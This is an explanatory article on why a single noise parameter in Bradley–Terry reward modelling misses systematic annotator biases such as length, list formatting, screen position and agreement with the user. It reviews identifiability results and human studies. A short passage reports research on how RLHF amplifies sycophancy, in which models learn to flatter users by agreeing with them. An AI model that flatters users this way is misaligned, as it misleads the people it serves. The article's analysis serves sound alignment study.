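# Systematic biases in human comparisons of AI text, and why a single noise parameter misses them

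## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people will probably prefer. Annotators, who may be paid workers or chatbot users, judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect many of these pairwise comparisons, fit a statistical model to them, and use that model to guide the language model's training.

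Many of the mistakes annotators make are systematic. They tend to pick answers that are longer, sound confident, or agree with them. The usual statistical model treats every departure from a person's true preference as random noise, and one number, the rationality parameter (β), sets how much noise there is. Whether one number can represent systematic errors depends on how an annotator's choice is turned into a training signal.

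### From the screen to the trained model

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared 150 pairs of anonymized answers. For each pair, they saw the prompt and the two answers, labeled Response A and Response B, in random order. They picked the answer that better satisfied the prompt, considering instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. The researchers used these choices to check a finished model, not to train one, but annotators whose choices are used for training see much the same screen. Each annotator has to reduce the six qualities to a single choice and decide how to weigh a factual slip against clumsy writing.

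Some interfaces also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models that has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one answer. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so most of this detail never reaches the reward model. One exception is *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, which scored a clear preference as 2, a slight one as 1 and a tie as 0, and trained on the average across annotators.

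Records of human comparisons usually contain little more than the texts and the choice. The format in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, for example, is a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. These records don't include the annotator's reasons, how long they took, or which answer appeared first on the screen.

Annotators cannot read every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A classic reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. In many newer reward models, called generative, a language model writes out some reasoning before it gives scores, often for two answers side by side.

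Then optimization begins. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), engineers at the chip company NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to each of 256 prompts at every step, with a generative reward model supplying part of the scores. How hard this process pushes toward high-reward answers is the optimization strength. (Some papers write optimization strength as β too, but it is a different quantity from the rationality parameter.)

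By this point the reward model is scoring answers that no person has compared. If the annotators tended to pick longer answers, the reward model has probably learned to score longer answers higher, and it applies that bias at each training step.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Getting scores out of choices takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. With the rationality parameter included, it reads:

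P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The terms r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the difference between them is the reward gap. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, with zero giving exactly one half. In other words, the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward gap times β, where β can be anything from zero upward. A few values show what β does to the chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer:

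| β | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0, the annotator chooses at random, regardless of the answers. At β = 5, the annotator usually picks the higher-scoring answer even when the scores are close. As β goes to infinity, the higher-scoring answer always wins, so each comparison becomes a hard constraint that the chosen answer must score at least as high as the rejected one (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*). Between these extremes, the formula puts most of the errors where the score gap is small, which is sensible if annotators make errors because the answers are hard to tell apart.

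To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable under the formula. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. With β set to 1, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. At the same β, the push from a single comparison is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the choice. Surprising choices therefore move the scores most, and one with a predicted probability of 10% pushes eighteen times as hard as one with a predicted probability of 95%.

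If β is set to 0.5 instead, the best-fitting gap for the same 70 annotators doubles to about 1.69, and the predicted choices don't change. Only the product of β and the gap affects the fit, so researchers cannot estimate β from choices alone. They also need scores they already know, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a calibration reward function. The common form of the Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that β is 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as holding β fixed as a measure of how noisy the feedback is overall. The same value then applies to every annotator and prompt, at any hour of the working day.

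Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to get rankings from paired comparisons. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites for the general rule, covers choices among any number of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects the rule to Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. AI researchers mostly call the rule Boltzmann-rational choice, after a distribution in statistical mechanics.

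Jeon and colleagues extended the rule into a general account of human feedback. They treated demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's arm and reaching for the off switch as choices from a set of options. A pairwise comparison is the easiest case because the person sees both options. The paper also justifies the formula's shape. If a person settles for good enough, and their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the Boltzmann distribution describes those choices without assuming anything further about the person. A larger ε means a lower β. So β measures how far short people fall, but not what draws them away from the best option.

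### Errors with and without a direction

Random error makes choices less consistent without favoring any kind of answer, while systematic bias pushes them in a predictable direction, such as toward the longer answer. If distracted annotators sometimes click the wrong button, their errors cancel out, and with enough annotators the majority settles on the better answer. A shared preference for length does not cancel out, so adding annotators who have it only reinforces the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

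Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, found that most existing methods for learning from human feedback assume people are noisy but unbiased, a model they call "of course, wrong". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list some of what it leaves out, including framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion, which psychologists have documented for decades. The model's noise parameter, β, multiplies the reward gap between the two answers, so lowering it moves the predicted probabilities closer to even but cannot change which answer is more likely to be chosen.

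A single noise parameter can still partly account for systematic bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which studied robots learning from several types of human feedback, found that setting β too high is especially harmful, and that a β learned from data can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. Modeling choices as noisy gives the biased ones less weight, which is better than trusting them completely, but it doesn't capture the direction of the bias.

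### Three standards for calling a choice biased

Calling a choice biased requires a standard to compare it with, and the choices themselves cannot provide one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they like least. In the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the sign of every score and of β leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Requiring β to be positive excludes the absurd reading, but only by assumption. A more ordinary ambiguity is harder to dismiss. If annotators pick the longer answer 65 times in 100, they may value the detail or they may be mistaking length for effort, and the tally would be the same in both cases.

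Calling a judgment wrong requires an outside standard. A judgment can contradict a known correct answer, change with something irrelevant, or be one the person would reject on reflection.

Bias is easiest to show when people's choices contradict a known answer. Researchers take questions with independently established answers, such as solved mathematics problems or well-referenced facts, pair a right answer with a wrong one, and count how often the wrong one wins. The count alone does not establish bias, since careless annotators also pick wrong answers. The errors must also follow a pattern, such as wrong answers winning more often when they are longer or more confident. This method does not work for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems about a goldfish is better, and those are the cases in which, as Lambert says, developers turn to preferences.

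Testing whether annotators are sensitive to something irrelevant requires an experiment but no answer key. The researcher changes one thing that should not matter and keeps everything else fixed. In a swap test, annotators see the same pair in both orders. To test a feature of the text itself, the researcher needs a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. One reversed choice proves little, because a tired annotator can reverse a close call by chance. The evidence is an overall preference across many pairs, such as the left-hand answer winning 55% of the time when each answer appears on the left half the time. Someone must also decide what counts as irrelevant. Screen order clearly is, but length may not be, because a longer answer often contains more information.

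Whether annotators would reject their own choice on reflection is the standard closest to what RLHF is supposed to serve, but it is also the hardest to gather evidence for. The same person has to judge again under better conditions, with more time, with the facts checked, or after learning what may have swayed them. The idea has precedents in economics. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their preferences. An annotator can pick the flattering answer and regret it after seeing why they chose it. But preferences also drift during and after labeling, so a changed verdict may be a new preference rather than a corrected mistake. A record of only the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer also can't show whether the annotator later changed their mind.

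The standards can also disagree. If someone thinks it over and still prefers the longer answer, that preference is not a bias by the standard of reflection, even if a counterfactual pair suggests that it is. A claim of "length bias" is therefore justified only if the standard behind it is sound.

### Where human comparisons count in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) is unusually open about how each signal was used. NVIDIA first trained specialist "teacher" models, then had a single student model learn from all of them. For the reasoning teacher, an AI judge (a language model) verified answers in mathematics and science, and programs ran the code against tests. For the alignment teacher, whose job is good conversation, the engineers relied mainly on RLHF and added newly collected preference data. That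 teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the student's first training stage. In the second stage, which aimed at chat quality and vision, its share was 30%, the largest of any teacher.

For subjects without an automatic check, the main alternative is the written rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for these subjects. The two are often combined. For example, NVIDIA's alignment teacher learned from the average of per-rubric scores, with each answer compared with a fixed answer from another company's model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general-purpose rubrics written by people predicted human preferences barely better than chance, so it used human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. Replacing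 the annotator with a rubric or an AI judge therefore does not necessarily remove the annotator's habits, since the replacement may have learned from the same comparisons.

Developers also reuse a few public collections of human preference data. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* on HelpSteer3, votes from visitors to the public Arena website, and some newer human data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses HelpSteer3 for its reward model and includes Arena votes in its RLHF training set. Any bias those annotators share can reach every model trained with their data.

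The largest closed developers disclose much less. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers users' interactions with the company's products and data made with experienced professionals, but does not mention whether people compared answers. None of the three companies states how much of its training relies on human choices.

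## Why a noise parameter cannot represent an error with a direction

No positive β makes the lower-scoring answer the favorite, but a systematic bias can. To allow for that, the choice formula needs a second term:

P(A over B) = logistic(β((r(A) − r(B)) + (b(A) − b(B))))

The new quantity, b, measures appeal that adds nothing to an answer's worth, such as the appeal of length alone. The difference b(A) − b(B) is the bias gap. When it is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

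### When length makes the worse answer win

Suppose a short answer is worth 1.0 and a long one 0.5, but length adds 0.8 to the long answer's appeal. Annotators then choose as if the long answer were worth 1.3. The reward gap is 0.5 in the short answer's favor and the bias gap is 0.8 against it, so they sum to −0.3.

| β | Short answer wins, no length bias | Short answer wins, with length bias |
|---|---|---|
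| 0.2 | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 28.9% |

More consistent annotators would pick the better answer more often if there were no bias, but with the bias they pick the worse answer more often. β multiplies the whole sum, so a positive β can change the size of −0.3 but not its sign. The short answer is picked most often at β = 0, when annotators choose at random and pick it half the time.

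More labels only make the wrong order more certain. At β = 1, the majority of 11 annotators favors the long answer about 69% of the time. With 101 annotators the figure is about 93%, and with 1,001 it is nearly 100%. A reward model trained on these choices converges to a score for the long answer 0.3 higher than the short one's.

The developer could not detect this bias from how well the model fits. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that when each answer carries its own fixed amount of bias, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choices exactly, with the bias added into the score. Xing's examples are a liking for familiar formats and for concise answers, so the bias can also favor short answers. If the developer tests such a reward model on new choices from the same annotators, it will predict them well because those choices reflect the same bias.

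Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) reached a similar result for answers that agree with the user in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assumed unlimited data, a reward model that can learn any scores, and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the learned reward favors agreeing answers on average if and only if the annotators' average log-odds do. Unlimited data therefore removes the noise but not any average bias toward agreement among the annotators.

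A single β cannot represent even a bias too weak to reverse any choice. If length adds only 0.3 to an answer's score, a short answer that is better by 0.5 keeps a lead of 0.2, and the choices look like those of an unbiased annotator with a β of 0.4. When the long answer is better by 0.5, its lead grows to 0.8, as if β were 1.6. The same annotators therefore look careless when the short answer is better and unusually accurate when the long one is.

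The claim that no positive β helps depends on where the bias enters. In the formula above, β multiplies both the reward and the bias. In Xing's version, an attention multiplier applies only to the reward gap, so closer attention can overcome the bias. With a length bonus of 0.8, for example, the short answer becomes the more likely choice once the multiplier exceeds 1.6. Which version fits real annotators is an empirical question, and the answer matters to anyone hoping that slower, more careful judging will help. It matters less to a developer who already has the labels, because changing β in the training formula does not change what the annotators chose.

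### When position makes choices noisier

Suppose annotators with a β of 1 prefer the left side of the screen and add a bonus of 2 to whichever answer appears there (an invented figure, and a large one). If one answer is better by 0.5, it wins 92.4% of the time when it appears on the left and 18.2% when it appears on the right. If the software randomizes the order, the better answer wins 55.3% of the time overall, down from 62.2% without the bonus. Unbiased annotators with a β of about 0.43 would produce the same 55.3%.

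So a lower β can account for most of the position bias here, but not all of it. When the reward gap is 2, the better answer wins 98.2% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The average is 74.1%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.53. For a gap of 6, the matching β is about 0.78. It is higher because a position bonus changes few choices when one answer is far better. Any single β will therefore get the spacing of some scores slightly wrong.

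When the order is random, the bonus cannot make the worse answer of a pair the favorite. The better answer gets +2 in half of the showings and −2 in the other half. Without any advantage in quality, its win rate would average exactly 50% across the two cases, and any real advantage raises the average above that.

This depends entirely on randomizing which answer appears on the left. If the software always puts the newer model's answer there, every answer from that model gets a bonus of 2, and one that is worse by 0.5 still wins 81.8% of the time. The reward model isn't given the answers' positions, but it can learn to reward whatever is distinctive about the newer model's writing.

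### Content, presentation or the annotator's state

The two examples suggest testing whether a bias averages out to zero for any given pair of texts. A reward model scores the text of an answer, and training averages over other things that vary between comparisons, such as the side of the screen, the person judging and the time of day. If the bias averages out, it only adds inconsistency, which a lower β can roughly represent. If it doesn't, the reward model learns it as part of the answer's quality. Which case applies depends on whether the bias follows the answer's content, its presentation, or the annotator's state.

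Biases toward length, formatting, confident wording and agreement with the user depend on the text, not on who reads it or which side of the screen it appears on, so the noise parameter β cannot represent them.

Biases of presentation, such as a preference for one screen position, average out if the software randomizes the presentation. If it doesn't, they can become biases of content, as with the newer model's answers above.

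The annotator's state is harder to classify. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, considered annotators whose judgments shift under stress or distress. If the shifts are independent and center on the person's usual preference, they act like noise. If working conditions push many annotators the same way for a long time, averaging does not remove the shift. In one hypothetical illustration, annotators make 20% of the labels in a shifted state that raises their preference for one type of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then moves by 3 percentage points, and two equally good answers end up with a reward gap of about 0.12. They proposed a hypothesis and a way to test it, but did not measure any annotators.

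Tiredness could cause either noise or bias. If tired annotators click at random, their β falls, but if they stop reading and pick whichever answer looks more thorough, they have a content bias that appears late in the day.

Noise alone can also produce a wrong ranking if some pairs are much noisier than others. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The annotators have no bias, but they look closely at B against C and only skim the other two pairs. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's lopsided win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

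This problem produces a detectable inconsistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. In the example, the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, so the third should be 2.4, but it is only 0.4. Xing found more of these mismatches in votes from the Arena website than chance would produce. This is evidence against a single score per answer with a single β, but it does not establish that uneven attention was the cause. The check cannot detect a pure content bias, such as a fixed bonus for length, because such a bias produces no mismatch.

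### What comparisons alone cannot settle

A developer who knows that length affected the choices still has to decide whether it should have. In the first example, the short answer won 42.6% of the time at β = 1. At least three accounts of the annotators predict that figure:

| Account | Worth of short answer | Worth of long answer | Bonus for length | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length misleads people | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
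| People value length | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 |
| People value length slightly and choose consistently | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3 |

This is a problem of identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of people's preferences as identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one. A million more comparisons of these two answers would give a more precise estimate of the 42.6% but would not rule out any of the three accounts.

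The last two rows differ because of the ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since the long answer ranks first in both rows. Larger scores make training change the model more, but the developer can offset that by reducing the optimization strength. Changing the optimization strength can't reconcile the top row with the other two, because the top row implies that the model should give a different answer.

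Comparisons can be very informative if people follow the standard formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result that people's comparisons completely determine the best behavior when they see everything relevant and choose in the Boltzmann-rational way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that noisy choosers reveal both the order of their options and how far apart the options are, while perfect choosers reveal only the order. Someone who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 10, but the error rate of someone who errs more often on close calls shows the size of the gap. That inference works only if errors depend on the reward gap in the way the formula assumes, and a bias toward length breaks this assumption.

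Xing proved that for any set of scores, some set of bias terms reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. A larger reward model or dataset does not remove this ambiguity.

The problem is older and more general than RLHF. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann described a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any pattern of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out from that alone what the person wanted. In the length example, the planner is the rule annotators use to choose,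 including any bonus for length.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible. For example, the person might want nothing, always do exactly what they want, or always do the opposite of what they want. A short program can construct each of these explanations from a record of the person's behavior. A believable explanation needs much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proof shows only that the absurd explanations are simple. The argument that a believable one must be complex is informal, though hard to dispute.

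Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behavior alone cannot supply them. They did not think the task was hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

Experiments need such assumptions too. A counterfactual pair can show that padding wins votes, but not that padding is worthless.

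Another approach is to include known biases in the annotator model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this depends on the current state of psychology, and that any bias missing from the list will distort the inferred preferences. Learning the biases from the data along with the preferences removes the need for a list, but runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### How much a wrong model of people costs

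Developers have to assume something about annotators, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result, both about people demonstrating a task rather than comparing answers.

A tiny error in the model of the person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The example is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because this person departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

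The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that behavior responds smoothly to reward. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a formal version of this assumption, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person. Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing video game. They also collected play from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to how these people played.

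This is a good reason to build better models of annotators, but it is less reassuring for anyone who keeps the standard one. With the true scores and β = 1, the standard model predicts that the short answer in the length example will win 62.2% of the time, but annotators pick it 42.6% of the time. That mismatch of about 20 points is enough to reverse the ranking. The theorem limits the error in the inferred reward but does not guarantee the right order. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the reward was identifiable, so their result does not address whether people value length or are misled by it.

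Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggest that a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality can harm inference more than the irrationality itself. Always assuming a Boltzmann-rational person, instead of using the correct type of irrationality, did much more harm than the differences between types of irrationality. One simulated person was shortsighted and walked toward a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. A program that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the distant reward could not be worth much more than the near one.

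### Fitting β to biased people

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a fitted β partly made up for systematic bias, but the setting was far from today's language models. Simulated people moved across a 10-by-10 grid of colored tiles, where each color carried a reward. Each had one of three biases. Myopia made them undervalue later rewards, extremal bias made them focus on the most intense moments of a route, and optimism (or pessimism) made them misjudge how likely good outcomes were.

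The researchers inferred the rewards in three ways: with a default β of 1, with a β fitted to earlier behavior under known rewards, and with the true model of the bias. Fitting β gave better results than the default for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. They measured performance by regret, where 0 is as good as using the true reward and 1 is no better than random. For people with both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The last two results are within each other's margin of error, but in many other conditions the true model did much better than the fitted β.

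Fitting β failed under optimism because the best value varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to others. When optimism or pessimism was strong, Boltzmann rationality described the behavior badly whatever the reward. Fitting also failed under severe myopia, where the standard model described the behavior almost perfectly but nearly every candidate reward fitted it equally well. A good fit therefore did not show that the inferred reward was right.

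These results come from demonstrations. For pairwise comparisons, the researchers simulated only myopia, and fitting β helped there too, but over a narrower range. Length bias acts like a bonus for an irrelevant feature of one option, and none of the three biases resembles that. The study therefore supports fitting β as a general precaution but provides little evidence about the biases that matter most in RLHF.

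Seven real users in the study also each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons under rewards they had been told. They had to steer the demonstrations in real time, at six steps a second, and fitting β clearly improved the inferred rewards. When making comparisons, they had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each color. They chose almost perfectly, and fitting β made no significant difference (p = 0.34). Comparing two long answers about an unfamiliar subject is much harder than this task.

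Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low because the formula then gives slips very low probabilities. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks the worse answer when the reward gap is 2. Under the true scores, that choice has a probability of 40% if the assumed β is 0.2, 12% if it is 1, and about 0.005% if it is 5. At a high β, the fit therefore moves toward false scores that make the slip more probable. If people never make mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low β only makes the conclusion less confident. In the grid worlds, setting β too low made the inferred reward values less accurate but barely affected the resulting behavior.

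The advice to err toward a low β does not always carry over to RLHF. The grid-world researchers fixed the overall size of the rewards, which gave β a definite meaning. A language model's reward scores usually have no fixed scale, so halving β for every comparison can double the fitted gaps between scores and change nothing else. Lowering β does matter if something else constrains the scale, such as a penalty on large scores, or if β varies between comparisons, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes. Even then, if annotators pick an answer because it is longer, setting β to zero for those comparisons discards their votes without adding any evidence for the shorter answer.

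## Length and formatting

"Length bias" can mean that longer answers win more often, that people prefer them even when the extra words add nothing, or that trained models favor length more than people do. The evidence supports the first and third claims, though longer answers win only slightly more often. When researchers pad an answer without improving it, people mostly pick the shorter version, which is evidence against the second claim.

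### How much longer the winners are

In public data, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. HH-RLHF is a collection of about 169,000 comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic published. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that its chosen answers average 956 characters and its rejected ones 940. These counts include the earlier conversation, which both answers share, so the relative difference is larger than it looks. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reported averages of 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) for chosen answers and 75.7 for rejected ones, a difference of about 5%, which at roughly four characters per token is the same 16 characters.

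Answer length varies far more than this from one prompt to the next, and the gap in HH-RLHF is only about a twentieth of the standard deviation. It is about a fifth in a second dataset that Park and colleagues examined, in which people compared short summaries of Reddit posts. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the answer's length as a separate input, its accuracy at predicting choices rose from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.

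The pattern is common, though not always strong. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, looked at 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer. But not all of these datasets record human choices. In one, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, and in another, a reward model judged the answers.

Formatting has a larger effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a pool of preference datasets for training reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64.

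Tallies like these cannot show whether a response won because of its length or its list formatting. The winning response may, for example, have come from a better model that also happens to write lists.

### Padding the same answer

To isolate such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs for five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For the length pairs, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to make it longer, and then shorten the longer version. Annotators compared the two rewrites, so incidental changes from rewriting affected both answers. They made the pairs for the other features the same way.

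The questions about length, lists and jargon came from a public chatbot site. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing.

Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgments per pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because it required expertise.

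People chose the lengthened answer only 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon 20.9% of the time. They were split about evenly on sycophancy. But they strongly preferred the list version, even though its content was meant to be the same.

The result for length is striking, but the judgments were not very consistent. The published agreement rates imply that all three annotators agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with about two in five for lists. The rewrites were also imperfect, because some of the "padding" was new information. In one example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. The new information came in much denser prose, however, and people may have been reacting to the prose.

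The annotators also had unusually good reasons to read carefully, since they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per study. Someone judging many pairs might still use length as a shortcut.

*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separated length from content more cleanly, though with image descriptions instead of chatbot answers. The experiment started with captions that people had written for photographs, and a language model made two longer versions of each. The verbose version used more words for the same content, while the composite version added details from four other people's captions of the same photograph. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the verbose version described "a total of three girls" engaged in the activity. The composite version added that they were sitting side by side and playing on a Nintendo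 Wii.

Thirty people each saw two descriptions of each of 30 images and chose the one they would want if they could not see the image. They preferred the composite to a verbose description of similar length (p < 0.001). They also preferred it to the original caption after adjustment for length (p = 0.01). Differences in readability or how common the words were did not explain the choices.

These people preferred specific information to length. But the instructions had warned them that a long description might contain less information than a short one. The researchers added the warning because annotators are known to use length as a shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell detail from padding when warned, but not how often they do so unprompted.

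### Matching the length of the rival answer

Hu and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by asking what length brings with it. They proposed that an answer's quality, as an annotator sees it, depends on the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance that the annotator will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measured it as conditional entropy, which is roughly the information in the answer that the question does not already determine.

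One of their checks separated the two parts by repeating each of GPT-4's answers three times. This tripled the length without adding information, and the answers then lost more often than they won. The judge was also GPT-4, so the result is not evidence of how people would judge.

For the human test, 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry compared answers to 805 prompts with a standard set of reference answers by GPT-4, which average 364 words. Some of the answers they judged came from models told to be concise, and others from models told to be detailed. In a second round, each answer faced a GPT-4 reference from the same 200-word band, so an answer of up to 200 words met a reference of up to 200 words. The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind of answer won:

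| Model and instruction | Standard reference | Reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

For GPT-4, matching lengths cut the gap between concise and detailed answers from 51 percentage points to 26, so about half of the concise answers' disadvantage came from being compared with longer ones.

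This does not show that people like length for its own sake. When GPT-4 wrote a reference to fit a lower word limit, it included less information as well as fewer words, so the concise answer was compared with a weaker reference in both respects. The length bands are also wide. References in the shortest band average 146 words, so a 50-word answer could still be compared with one three times as long.

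The results for the other two models are harder to explain. Their concise answers gained almost nothing when the rival answer was also short, and Qwen's did slightly worse. If people simply penalized the shorter answer, removing the difference in length should have helped these models too. They may have been losing to GPT-4 on quality anyway. Either way, the large improvement for GPT-4's concise answers is not a general measure of length bias.

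### Errors that annotators miss

People may dislike obvious padding and still be too generous to a long answer that contains mistakes. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with 40 general questions that need no expertise. GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to each, about 50 or 100 words long, with or without factual and language errors. The researchers then checked the answers by hand. The major errors were easy to spot; for example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

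Two groups compared the answers. The first was 377 crowd workers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The second was 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use a logistic formula much like the Bradley–Terry model's.

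| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Under the Elo formula, their ratings imply that the long answer would win about 58% of the time, compared with about 31% under the experts' ratings.

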